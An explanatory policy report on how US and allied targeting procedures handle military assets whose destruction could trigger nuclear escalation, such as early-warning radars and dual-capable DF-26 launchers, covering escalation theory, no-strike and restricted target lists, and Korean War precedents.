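# Restrictions on striking nuclear-sensitive targets when AI speeds up conventional targeting

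## What is a nuclear-sensitive target, and why might an attacker spare it?

A nuclear-sensitive target is a military asset whose loss could prompt nuclear escalation, either because it has a nuclear role or because the enemy may believe its nuclear forces need it. In a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, such assets are mixed in with ordinary targets, and an attacker often has good military reasons to hit them. The early-warning radar at RAF Fylingdales, on the North York Moors in England, is a clear example.

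The U.S. Space Force's *RAF Fylingdales, U.K.* puts missile warning first among the site's missions. The radar sends its data to the Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, to US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and to Britain's own warning centre. It is one of the sites that would alert both governments to incoming nuclear missiles. But the radar also tracks satellites, and since August 2007 it has supported American ballistic missile defence. During the 2026 war between Iran and the US-Israeli coalition, the RAF squadron there watched for launches of Iranian conventional missiles and warned British troops in the Middle East, as Forces News reported in *Uncovering the secrets of the RAF base protecting lives*. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had anticipated this use in *For Better or for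 Worse* (2019), which identified Fylingdales as the one American early-warning radar of its kind likely to matter much against non-nuclear ballistic missiles.

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war, and NATO interceptors keep shooting down Russian conventional missiles. To get more missiles through, a Russian planner would have a strong reason to strike the radar that helps cue the interceptors. Britain and the United States would then lose part of their warning of nuclear attack, and they could not be sure why Russia had struck the radar.

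The planner's motive is plausible. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked this sort of equipment in 2026. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, counted attacks on radars, satellite communications and key aircraft at at least seven American bases in five countries. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told him that the pattern suggested Iran had chosen these targets deliberately. Fixed radars are easier to hit than aircraft in flight, and losing them hurts everything that depends on them. On the first day of the war, Iran damaged a very large AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar. It belongs to the same broad family as the strategic warning radars in the United States, in Greenland and at Fylingdales, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*.

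### The kinds of asset

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, command posts and procedures a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. (Acton writes C3I, which adds intelligence.) Much of NC3 also serves conventional forces. This report uses "dual-use" for anything that serves both nuclear and conventional operations, while US targeting manuals use it for things that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station. A "dual-capable" weapon system can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. "Entanglement" is the broader term for any mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or command systems such that an attack on one can harm or threaten the other.

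Warning sensors are the most discussed group. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear launches and also cue defences against conventional missiles. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* that Russian warning radars track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites, so the United States might strike the radars to protect the satellites. New weapons can make other sensors targets too. A boost-glide weapon is launched by a rocket and then glides at great speed through the upper atmosphere. Ballistic missile radars would largely miss it, and satellites would probably be the best means of spotting it. Acton concluded that an American non-nuclear glider would give Russian warning satellites a new role in conventional war, and so give the United States a reason to attack them.

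Communication nodes raise the same problem. The Russian contributors to Acton, Arbatov and colleagues' *Entanglement* (2017) write that some communication satellites help control missile submarines at sea and bombers on patrol. They add that Russian military thinkers believe NATO's precision weapons depend on space systems, a weakness Russia could hardly ignore even in a non-nuclear war.

Command posts are harder to classify as nuclear or conventional from the outside. Some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, so the brigades' command links may share buildings or cables. The Pentagon warned in its 2019 report on Chinese military power that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could also degrade nuclear command and so create nuclear "use-or-lose pressures". Defense News quoted the warning in *Why the Pentagon must think harder about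 inadvertent escalation*.

Warhead stores are a less obvious case. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, in regional stores and in a hardened central one in the Qinling mountains, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Each regional missile base has an "equipment inspection" unit that looks after the warheads, and support regiments may move them to the brigades by road and rail. An attacker who cuts a conventional missile brigade's supply line may therefore also cut the route nuclear warheads would travel, though no public document states this explicitly.

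Radars in China's air-defence network help protect both its nuclear and its conventional forces. An air campaign normally begins by suppressing such radars so that bombers can get through, and any gap this opens also exposes the nuclear missiles behind them. Some airfields and ports are also nuclear-sensitive, because Russia keeps nuclear-armed bombers and submarines there alongside ordinary aircraft and vessels.

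A silo for an intercontinental missile is a simpler case. Its purpose is clear, and Kristensen and colleagues place China's three new silo fields beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

### A missile that can carry either warhead

The DF-26 is a Chinese ballistic missile that travels on a six-axle truck and flies about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the American bases on Guam. It can strike land targets or ships with a conventional warhead. It can also carry a nuclear warhead, and it appears to have fully replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role.

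The DF-26 force has grown quickly. The Pentagon counted 18 launchers in 2018, and 300 launchers and 550 missiles in 2025. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, by Kristensen and colleagues, estimates about 300 launchers in eight brigades as of mid-2026, with two more brigades possibly under construction, but cautions that the Pentagon's figure may include launchers for unfinished bases. It assigns perhaps 100 warheads to the whole force and assumes that roughly a third of the launchers have a nuclear mission. Most DF-26s probably serve conventional missions only.

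Opinion has shifted on whether an attacker can tell a nuclear DF-26 from a conventional one. In 2018 Acton and colleagues relayed reports that a single version of the missile could carry either warhead. *China's DF-26*, from Arms Control Wonk, cites the Chinese slogan "change the warhead, not the missile" and a Chinese description of at least four warhead types that crews could apparently swap in the field, even with the missile already on its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and people, which probably limits how freely a unit can switch. The Pentagon now lists three variants, and in September 2025 China paraded a conventional one, the DF-26D. If the lettering follows that of the DF-21, the A model is nuclear, the C model conventional and the D model an anti-ship missile, but nobody outside China has confirmed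 this. Identifying the brigade doesn't always help either, because the 646 Brigade at Korla reportedly trains for both missions.

If one-third of the launchers have nuclear missions and the attacker cannot tell which, a strike on five launchers picked at random would hit at least one with a nuclear mission about 87 times in 100. A strike on ten would do so about 98 times in 100. These figures are only illustrative, because real strikes are not random and nuclear missions probably cluster in particular brigades. In peacetime, a launcher with a nuclear mission most likely has no warhead aboard. However, a war would probably follow weeks of rising tension, during which the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, could release warheads to the units.

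An American officer who sees a Chinese DF-26 lift off towards Guam also cannot be certain that the warhead is conventional.

### From a conventional strike to nuclear use

Inadvertent escalation is caused by an act that the attacker did not expect the enemy to see as escalatory. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, wrote the classic account of it. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen 1982) examined NATO's northern flank, where allied navies hunting Soviet attack submarines would also have run into the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen 1992) extended the argument to land and air warfare. Posen argues that competent conventional operations can cause escalation even without an accident or a leader who prefers to go nuclear, because the enemy government may see the combined destruction as a campaign against its nuclear deterrent.

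Posen wrote mostly about forces that met on or near the battlefield. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, extended the argument to satellites, radars and transmitters that may be thousands of kilometres from the fighting. He calls a strike on such an asset "incidental" when the attacker means to weaken only the enemy's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear ones. Such a strike could lead to nuclear use in several ways.

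One reason to spare these targets is that striking them could make a state fear losing its nuclear forces, which strategists call crisis instability. China and Russia have long worried that the United States might try to destroy their nuclear weapons, perhaps with conventional munitions alone, and rely on missile defences to intercept any that survived. They may therefore see an attack on a radar as the first step in such a campaign. A hunt for attack submarines looks just like a hunt for missile submarines, and Acton and colleagues expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to worsen the problem, because navies can use them more aggressively with no crew at risk. An attacker could also cause this fear by mistake, for example by striking a nuclear-armed DF-26 missile that it took for a conventional one.

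The first response would probably fall short of nuclear use. A frightened government might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue threats. It would see these steps as defensive, but Washington could take any of them as a sign that it meant to use nuclear weapons first. In an extreme case, Russia might fire a limited nuclear strike to frighten the United States into stopping. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge. Yet according to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

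Missing or false warning can also lead to nuclear escalation. A state that plans to launch before incoming warheads land needs more than one kind of sensor it can trust. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* write that Moscow could take the loss of its early-warning satellites as the prelude to an attack on its nuclear forces and begin the sequence for launching intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, the launch itself would then probably wait until ground radars confirmed an attack or until someone destroyed those radars. Planners should therefore be wary of striking the radars with conventional weapons, because under such a procedure the strike can take the place of radar confirmation.

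Even without a strict procedure, a country with fewer sensors has fewer ways to find out that an alarm is false, and it has little time to check. China may be moving towards the same kind of posture. The Pentagon believes China intends to adopt what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", although Kristensen and colleagues see no proof of a formal change and think the new silos and satellites could also fit the existing strategy. If China does change its posture, Acton argues, an incidental strike on its warning sensors could persuade Beijing that it must use its missiles or lose them.

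The remaining danger is that the victim reads the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". In the Fylingdales scenario, Russia blinds part of the American warning system so that its conventional missiles can reach targets in Europe, and Washington concludes that Russia is clearing the way for limited nuclear strikes on the American homeland. Unlike crisis instability, this danger can arise even if the victim does not fear for its own arsenal, so it can affect even the United States, whose nuclear forces nobody is likely to disarm.

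Acton adds a variation specific to American strategy. In a nuclear war, the United States plans to limit the damage by destroying enemy missiles before they launch and intercepting others in flight, which requires extremely good intelligence and tracking. If an enemy were steadily wearing down those systems with conventional weapons, officials might fear that they had to act before they lost the ability to limit damage. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said openly that it would consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton thinks a nuclear threat, or conventional strikes deeper inside enemy territory, would be more likely than nuclear use.

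These arguments concern a war that has not happened, and specialists disagree about how large the risk is. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, in the Chinese chapter of *Entanglement*, call it real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. The Russian chapter reports that Russia's strategic community mostly expects escalation to be a deliberate choice. Acton replies that this confidence is dangerous, because leaders who think inadvertent escalation is improbable will do little to prevent it in peacetime and will be quicker in wartime to assume that an ambiguous strike was meant as a threat.

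### Lawful to strike, unwise to strike

Attacking a dual-use radar or a DF-26 launcher can still be lawful. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A radar that helps to cue interceptors in a conventional war meets that test. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, but that assessment was not designed for harm that would occur only if the attack frightened enemy leaders into launching nuclear weapons. The case for sparing the radar is therefore mostly one of prudence. The legal and prudential judgements can differ sharply when the military advantage is small, as it was in 2024 when Ukraine struck the Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that Ukraine probably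 gained little, since the radar faced away from most of the country, while the attack weakened Russia's strategic warning and raised the risk of escalation.

Someone has to make the prudential judgement before a strike, and armed forces choose targets in a fairly settled sequence. The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. An early step is target nomination, in which an analyst or unit proposes something for attack before others validate, approve and strike it. Deliberate targeting handles planned targets, often days ahead, while dynamic targeting handles those that turn up too late for the normal plan.

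Attackers usually assess a fixed radar through deliberate targeting, which gives them time to ask what else the radar does. A mobile missile launcher leaves its garage, stops, fires and moves on, so they tend to handle it through dynamic targeting. They are therefore likely to have the least time to assess the mobile DF-26, the target that most needs careful thought.

Software now does part of the targeting work. An AI decision-support system detects, ranks or describes possible targets, or matches weapons to them, to help a person decide. Automated list-building relies on category codes, the numbers that show what each facility in the American target database does. The code for an early-warning radar identifies the radar's function but not whether the enemy would treat its loss as the start of a nuclear attack.

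Official lists only partly cover nuclear-sensitive targets. A no-strike list protects places such as hospitals, chiefly because the law of war protects them. A restricted target list holds valid military targets that forces may strike only within stated limits or with a named authority's approval. The US Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR) process sends certain targets to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval. "Escalation-risk flag" is a descriptive term, not an official category, for any marker warning that a strike on a particular target could provoke nuclear escalation. Someone must attach the flag or write the rule that software uses to attach it, and a satellite image of DF-26 garages will not show which launchers have the nuclear mission.

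## Which rules could protect such a target?

In American procedure, a nuclear-sensitive target fits best on the restricted target list, which can limit strikes on an enemy's missile-warning radar, for example, without treating the radar as unlawful to hit. The no-strike list is meant for civilian places, and the sensitive target approval and review (STAR) process can move the decision to Washington. All three depend on someone noticing the target's nuclear role in time to record it, and the published procedure covers that role only indirectly.

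Much of the procedure is public. Joint Publication 3-60 (2018 edition), the main American targeting manual, describes the overall cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out how analysts build the file on a target and move it towards approval, and their *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets the rules for protected sites and for estimating civilian harm. Defense Daily describes a later edition of the no-strike instruction, 3160.01C, as classified, so current practice may differ from the 2015 text in ways outsiders cannot see.

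Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed state that has a large radar on its coast. Like Fylingdales, the radar warns of nuclear attack and helps to cue interceptors. Those interceptors keep shooting down American conventional missiles, so American air commanders want the radar destroyed.

### Guidance and the target's file

The targeting cycle in Joint Publication 3-60 begins with the commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. Washington shapes these through the rules of engagement, the orders that define when and against what American forces may fight. At this stage a commander, the Secretary of Defense or the President could forbid attacks on the enemy's strategic warning system.

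A ban of this kind would probably protect the coastal radar better than any later step in the process. Validation later tests every proposed target against the commander's guidance, so the radar would fail and staff would remove it from the plan's target lists. The ban would also cover radars that analysts had not yet examined. But forces would have to avoid striking every radar in the class, including some that did far more for air defence than for nuclear warning, and subordinates would still have to decide which radars belonged to the class.

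If the guidance does not mention warning radars, the coastal radar enters target development. Analysts work from its record in the Modernized Integrated Database, the national store of military intelligence on foreign facilities and forces. The record gives the radar an identification number, a location and a category code for its main function. When a facility has several functions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards let analysts either pick one main function and describe the others in a free-text statement, or create separate records, each with its own code.

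The free-text statement must also record whether a facility is "dual-use", but the manuals use that term for facilities with both civilian and military functions, and both of the coastal radar's functions are military. Its role in nuclear warning therefore has no standard marker. Unless analysts give that role its own record and code, it will appear only in prose, and only if someone thinks to include it.

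The most useful part of the file is the target expectation statement. In it, analysts must predict how an attack would affect the enemy's capability, how large that effect would be, and how long recovery would take. They must also predict what military or political advantage or disadvantage the attack would bring the American force, and how the enemy would react to the loss.

The question about the enemy's reaction is the closest the published procedure comes to flagging escalation risk. A careful analyst could answer that the enemy might take the radar's destruction for the start of a nuclear attack. But the Joint Chiefs tell analysts to concentrate on the target system, the network the target belongs to, so it is natural to read "reaction" as repair or replacement.

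The sample files in the standards follow the narrower reading. One describes an invented relay and control centre that also serves as a long-range early-warning site for "Country X's" air defence forces. The sample analyst estimates that losing it would cut the country's early-warning radar capability by 15 percent, that recovery would take three to six weeks, and that the enemy would bring in portable radar vehicles within seven to ten days. The entry for military or political advantages and disadvantages reads "currently unknown". The site detects aircraft, so one wouldn't expect its file to discuss nuclear war. But an analyst who followed the same pattern for the coastal radar could leave the political question open and still have a complete file.

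Another sample comes much closer to nuclear forces. It starts with an intercontinental ballistic missile, one of four that Country X owns, then switches without explanation to a Cisco router that the missile unit uses. According to the sample, disabling the router would disrupt Country X's ability to order launches and might make its crews take longer to prepare the missiles. If Country X blamed the United States, there might be "little political impact" because it constantly accuses Washington of such things. Its network administrators would probably just replace the router.

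The Joint Chiefs wrote this sample to show what kind of text belongs in each field, not to set policy, and its vetting comments repeat word for word those in the sample for the relay centre. It is not evidence that American officers expect a nuclear power to tolerate an attack on its launch communications. It does show that one analyst can settle the matter with a one-sentence guess, without having to consider whether a government that suddenly cannot reach its missiles might conclude that a disarming attack has begun.

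Some targets need no expectation statement. The Joint Chiefs exempt military units, personnel and equipment from this level of development, and from vetting, when they clearly perform a military function by their nature and purpose and other intelligence rules already govern their records. The coastal radar is a fixed facility and would normally go through the full process. A DF-26 launcher probably would not, because it is plainly military equipment belonging to a missile brigade. A joint force may still choose to develop a unit fully as a target, though the Joint Chiefs call this rare. The question about the enemy's reaction is therefore probably optional for the DF-26, the missile whose warhead an attacker is least able to identify.

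### Vetting

In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the file is accurate. The joint force sends the file to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Others may take part by invitation, but their votes are not required. A routine request covers about 20 targets and allows ten working days, while an expedited one allows 48 hours.

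The agencies examine nine elements of the file, including the category code, the description of the target's functions and the expectation statement. Each agency then concurs, concurs with comments, disagrees or abstains. A missing vote does not count as an abstention, and staff must report it to the person who validates the target.

This gives the coastal radar a useful chance of protection. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who knows the radar belongs to the enemy's nuclear warning network could object that the file leaves out one of the radar's main functions. Because that objection is about accuracy, the agency could properly vote on it.

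The same analyst could not use the risk of starting a nuclear war as a reason to vote against the target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards, concerns about engaging a target belong to validation and do not affect votes. Agencies can raise such concerns alongside their votes, and the form prompts them to consider two: harm to civilians and protected places, and "intelligence gain/loss", meaning what would be lost by destroying something that American intelligence is monitoring.

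An intelligence agency can use the second prompt to ask for a target to be put on the restricted list. In one sample file, the National Security Agency asks the joint force to restrict an individual target because the agency would lose information if he died. No matching prompt covers escalation, although an agency could raise it in its comments. There would therefore be a clearer way to protect the coastal radar for containing an American signals source than for its role in warning the enemy of nuclear attack.

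Vetting is also optional, according to the Joint Chiefs, though they advise commanders against forgoing it and warn that doing so may significantly increase operational risk. The agencies' opinions do not bind the commander either. A dissenting vote records the disagreement but does not block the target, and the commander decides whether to impose any restriction an agency requests. This arrangement is sensible under military law and practice because the commander answers for the operation, but it means that the people most likely to recognise a target's nuclear role can only advise.

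### Validation and the two lists

A candidate becomes a target when an authorised officer, often the command's director of operations, validates it by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser recommends whether the target is valid and what restrictions should apply.

The coastal radar would easily pass the legal test, for the same reasons as any radar that cues interceptors. The officer must then decide which list to put it on.

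The no-strike list looks attractive because its name promises the result that an advocate of restraint wants. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction reserves it for entities that are civilian or noncombatant in function, and it exists to prevent breaches of international law and damage to relations with partners and local people. Staff build the first version by searching the database for a core set of category codes. These include:

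| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 42140 | Nuclear power plants |
| 431XX | Water supply facilities |
| 434XX | Medical facilities |
| 439XX | Dams |
| 496XX | Civilian schools |
| 75300 | Civilian refugee camps |
| 776XX | Religious, cultural and historical institutions |
| 778XX | Diplomatic facilities |

Code 42140 is the only one of these with "nuclear" in its name, and it is unrelated to nuclear forces. The Joint Chiefs protect power plants because hitting one could contaminate air, food, soil or water. They put facilities that support human space flight in the same category, the most sensitive one, because an attack could endanger astronauts. The coastal radar fits none of these descriptions, and neither would a missile base or nuclear command post.

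A warhead store comes somewhat closer to being protected. The method for estimating civilian harm includes checking whether an attack could release a chemical, biological or radiological plume, so a planner who knew that a building held warheads would have to consider contamination. That check concerns the health of people downwind and would not show whether the enemy's leaders saw the strike as an attempt to disarm them.

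Category codes work well for the no-strike list because they record a site's function, which is the reason for protecting a hospital. A search for code 43410 finds hospitals, and staff can remove the few that the enemy has turned to military use. The same method would be less reliable for nuclear-sensitive targets, because a search could find sites recorded as intercontinental missile bases but miss the nuclear role of dual-capable launchers and shared cables.

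The instruction leaves one way round the definition, because the Secretary of Defense or the President may change the no-strike categories as the military or political situation requires. Regional commands may also add categories under their rules of engagement. The Secretary or the President could therefore order warning radars added to the no-strike list. The list would be a practical way to protect them because staff distribute it widely and can display it as an overlay in battle management systems, and targets must pass a check against its latest version before attack.

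The argument against putting nuclear-sensitive targets on the no-strike list is that the list would then include entries with opposite legal status. A hospital is listed because attacking it would normally be unlawful, and it can lose protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. A radar that cues interceptors serves a military purpose in its normal use, so officers who treated it like a hospital would have grounds to remove it at once. If they kept it on the list anyway, they might begin to regard the other entries as matters of policy too. Separate lists avoid this confusion, and the Joint Chiefs require commands to keep the no-strike and restricted lists distinct.

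The restricted target list is designed for cases like the radar's. A target goes on the list after validation and remains a valid military target. The instruction's grounds for restriction include operational, political and environmental concerns, civilian harm, loss of intelligence and the rules of engagement. Nuclear escalation is not named, but it fits easily under "political". The limits can range from a condition on timing or weapon to a complete ban on striking the target.

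Elements of the joint force usually propose the entries and their commander approves them, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards also allow higher authorities to order a target added to the list. Together, the two documents require the following items. The entries on the right are invented examples of what a restriction on the coastal radar might contain.

| Required item | Possible entry for the coastal radar |
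|---|---|
| Target | Coastal early-warning radar, with its database number |
| Restriction, and exactly how it limits attack | No destruction, jamming or cyber attack |
| Who proposed it | Intelligence staff of the regional command |
| Who imposed it, and when | The joint force commander, before the first strikes |
| Reason | The enemy may take the radar's loss for preparation for a nuclear attack |
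| Duration | Until lifted |
| Who may approve an attack or lift the restriction | The President |

If such an entry forbids only explosive weapons, a cyber unit might still blind the radar and cause the same alarm in the enemy's capital. If the commander who wants the radar destroyed can also lift the restriction, the entry only prompts that commander to reconsider.

A restriction can also expire too soon. In the Joint Chiefs' sample file for the relay centre, an admiral forbids lethal operations without prior coordination with the CIA, and the restriction lasts 90 days. That may suit an intelligence operation, but the coastal radar would still matter to nuclear warning after that, and might matter more as the enemy lost other sensors.

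Restricted targets also remain in the plan. The Joint Chiefs say planners choose from a "menu" made up of the restricted list and the joint target list, which holds unrestricted targets. They tell commands not to leave a target out of planning just because an attack would be unwise at present. This keeps the coastal radar's file current, so a commander can return to it if the war changes. Planners looking for ways to help their bombers get through will also keep seeing the radar as a possible target.

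### Approval in theatre and in Washington

Subordinate commands next nominate targets for attack from either list. A board combines and ranks the nominations, and the joint force commander approves the result as the joint integrated prioritized target list. This approval validates the targets a second time, because a target that was valid for planning must now be valid for engagement. The coastal radar could reach this stage still restricted, and the board's officers would then need whatever permission its entry required.

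The STAR process is another way to refer a strike decision to higher authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's no-strike instruction requires combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, to treat a target as "sensitive" when the expected harm to civilians, political consequences or other significant adverse effects would exceed set thresholds. The rules of engagement normally set those thresholds for each operation. The glossary defines a sensitive target more simply, and rather circularly, as one for which planned actions warrant review and approval by the Secretary of Defense or the President.

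If the estimated civilian casualties exceed the cutoff for the operation, the target is "CDE 5-High" (CDE stands for collateral damage estimation) and automatically sensitive. The Joint Chiefs add that other targets can be sensitive too, though people often associate STAR with civilian casualties, partly because that threshold is a number. A target near a border is sensitive if planners cannot keep the weapon's effects from crossing it. An attack on a raised canal may go to STAR even when the casualty estimate is low, because it could harm the environment and widen the effects of the conflict.

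These examples support the argument that the coastal radar could qualify. It might stand on an empty headland with only its crew inside, so an attack would cause almost no civilian harm. The political consequences could still be enormous, and the definition covers them. But the threshold is hard to apply to them. Officers can compare an estimated 12 deaths with a limit of 10, but the public text gives no unit for the political effect of weakening an enemy's nuclear warning. Someone in the regional command has to judge that the effect is large enough before officials in Washington have seen the case.

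The rules for what happens next are in a separate instruction, CJCSI 3122.06, which is classified, so outsiders cannot know whether it requires every proposed strike on nuclear command systems to go to Washington, or whether the President can delegate such decisions in advance. They also cannot know how much the regional command must explain about the enemy's likely reaction, or what happens when a fleeting target appears and no decision arrives. The instruction may well address nuclear escalation explicitly, but the public definition establishes only that a commander could refer the coastal radar to higher authority for that reason.

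### The last check, and the exceptions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require forces to check a target against the latest no-strike list before attacking it. For dynamic targeting, they repeat that forces must check each lawful target against that list to make sure it is not a protected entity. They use weaker wording for the restricted list, where a check should ensure that nobody violates a restriction, "when applicable". Joint Publication 3-60 partly makes up for this by having staff review restrictions, including the restricted list, before they engage a fleeting target. On paper, though, the compulsory final check in the no-strike instruction covers protected entities such as hospitals and schools, so a radar on the restricted list could pass it.

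The instruction also has narrow exceptions for urgent cases. Normally, when the enemy uses a protected place such as a school for military purposes, the regional command must move it from the no-strike list to a target list before anyone attacks it. Forces may skip that step if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is time-sensitive, or if troops are in contact with the enemy and taking fire from the place. The Secretary of Defense can limit this authority through the rules of engagement.

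Both situations concern only entities that were on the no-strike list, or would belong there, because they had a protected function, so neither covers a valid military target on the restricted list. An officer could not use these exceptions to ignore a restriction on the coastal radar or a DF-26 brigade, however urgent the strike. A crew under attack from a missile launcher would rely on the general right of self-defence, which still applies.

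The larger weakness is that urgent strikes may involve targets nobody has listed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that in a crisis, forces may attack entities that have been neither fully developed nor vetted as targets. For these cases, they say the joint force, or whichever unit develops and strikes the target, should keep a standing restriction list of sensitive entities in the area. Officers must consider the list when they validate a fleeting target.

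This standing list could be a practical protection for mobile nuclear forces. It might name a brigade, a type of vehicle or a patrol area, so a crew would not need a file on a particular launcher. But keeping the list is recommended rather than required, and its stated purpose is to reduce risk to friendly assets during operations. A unit could satisfy that purpose by listing the places where American agents or special forces are working, while leaving out everything that matters to the enemy's nuclear command. Commands may also adapt their validation and listing procedures to fit the pace of operations, provided authorised people still place targets on the lists.

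The coastal radar, by contrast, has probably had a file for years. Suppose the file mentions only air defence. The category code is correct but incomplete, and the agencies concur because each statement in the file is true. The legal adviser rightly finds the radar a lawful target. Few civilians live nearby, so the casualty estimate stays below the threshold and the commander sees no reason to call the target sensitive. The radar is correctly absent from the no-strike list, and no one has proposed a restriction. Aircraft then destroy it without anyone breaking a rule.

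If the analyst had added a sentence about nuclear warning, the vetting agencies could have confirmed it, the commander could have restricted the target, and the President might have decided whether to strike. These safeguards could still fail if the record were outdated or wrong.

### NATO and other states

NATO's joint targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, also uses no-strike and restricted lists, but it gives member governments a more visible collective role. The North Atlantic Council, where all of them decide by consensus, can designate entities for protection. Ministers and ambassadors could therefore protect the coastal radar for political reasons before any commander had nominated it, which is an advantage over the American texts. The need for consensus could also make the protection slow to adopt or to remove. Allies can attach reservations to the doctrine, as Germany has, so they need not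 all apply it in the same way. A member state fighting outside a NATO operation would follow its own national rules.

Much less is public about the rules of other nuclear-armed states. Micah Zenko, an American political scientist, said in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* that the United States was the only great power to make its military doctrine so widely available. He said China and Russia do not. Their armed forces may have restrictions similar to or stricter than the American ones, but outsiders would have little way to check.

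Russia has been more open about what it does not want others to attack. Its published policy on nuclear deterrence, revised in 2024, lists the conditions for possible nuclear use. One is enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. An American analyst writing the expectation statement for a Russian warning radar could cite this policy. The policy does not show whether a Russian planner must ask the same question about Fylingdales.

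In an unusual public treaty, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other places that hold nuclear materials. It resembles a no-strike list that both sides help to write, but it does not name missile bases, command posts or warning radars. Far less is public about India's internal rules for those targets than about the American ones.

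Israel has described parts of its targeting procedure, largely in response to criticism over Gaza, and its accounts focus on legal advice and precautions for civilians. None of the enemies it has fought in recent years has had nuclear weapons, so its officials have had little reason to explain how they would treat a radar whose loss might frighten a nuclear-armed government.

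## Have such limits held in past wars?

Limits on striking near a nuclear-armed power have held best when one government controlled every aircraft and could draw the limit on a map. Throughout the Korean and Vietnam wars, American presidents had a policy of not bombing the Soviet Union or China, although they loosened many of the rules near the borders. Such limits have held less well since 2024. Ukraine has attacked Russian warning radars and bombers, India has hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, and Iran has damaged an American-made warning radar in Qatar.

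The limits in the Korean and Vietnam wars protected territory rather than nuclear forces. They therefore show whether a government can restrain its own air force, but not whether an analyst will recognise that a radar on an enemy's coast has a nuclear role.

### Korea

In the Korean War, the United States led a United Nations force against North Korea, which borders China and the Soviet Union. American orders forbade attacks across either border, partly because China could invoke its treaty with the Soviet Union. When the war began in June 1950, the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only ten months earlier, and China had none.

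Crews broke the orders by mistake. American pilots attacked targets in Manchuria and Siberia at least three times before November 1950, according to *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's official history (Schnabel, 1972). After one attack, on a Soviet airfield in October 1950, an American diplomat in Moscow urged Washington to establish the facts and publish them, because he suspected the Soviets of collecting incidents for propaganda. According to a note to his telegram, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*, the United States apologised through the United Nations, offered to pay for the damage, relieved the commander of the air group and disciplined the two pilots.

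A harder test came at the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. On 5 November 1950, with Chinese troops already fighting in Korea, General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, ordered his air force to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges. He mentioned the plan to Washington only in a routine teleconference. His air commander, General George Stratemeyer, thought it deserved more attention and sent the Air Force a separate message, which arrived about three and a half hours before the bombers were to take off.

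Officials at the Defense and State Departments consulted one another and telephoned President Truman, who was in Missouri. They worried that bombs might fall on Chinese soil, and they had promised to consult Britain before taking that risk. Truman said he would approve the raid only if MacArthur's troops faced an immediate and serious threat. With an hour and twenty minutes to spare, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the Manchurian border. The review was quick, but it took place only because one general thought his superiors should know about the raid.

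The ban on bombing the bridges lasted less than a day. MacArthur protested that every hour of delay would mean more American and other UN casualties, although two days earlier he had advised Washington against hasty conclusions about the Chinese. Truman still feared an accident but gave way because MacArthur was on the scene and felt so strongly. The Joint Chiefs' reply, published by the State Department as *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief, Far East*, allowed attacks on the Korean ends of the bridges but not on dams or power plants on the river. It also warned that China and the Soviet Union might take the bombing for an attack on Manchuria.

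Allies could also tighten the limits. By mid-November, Chinese-based jets were attacking American aircraft and escaping across the river. The Joint Chiefs proposed letting pilots chase them six or eight miles into Manchuria, and Secretary of Defense George Marshall later testified that he, Truman and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had all supported the idea. American ambassadors then consulted key allies, who all objected, and Washington dropped it. Those allies had influence because their troops were fighting under the American-led command and the United States did not want to appear to be acting alone.

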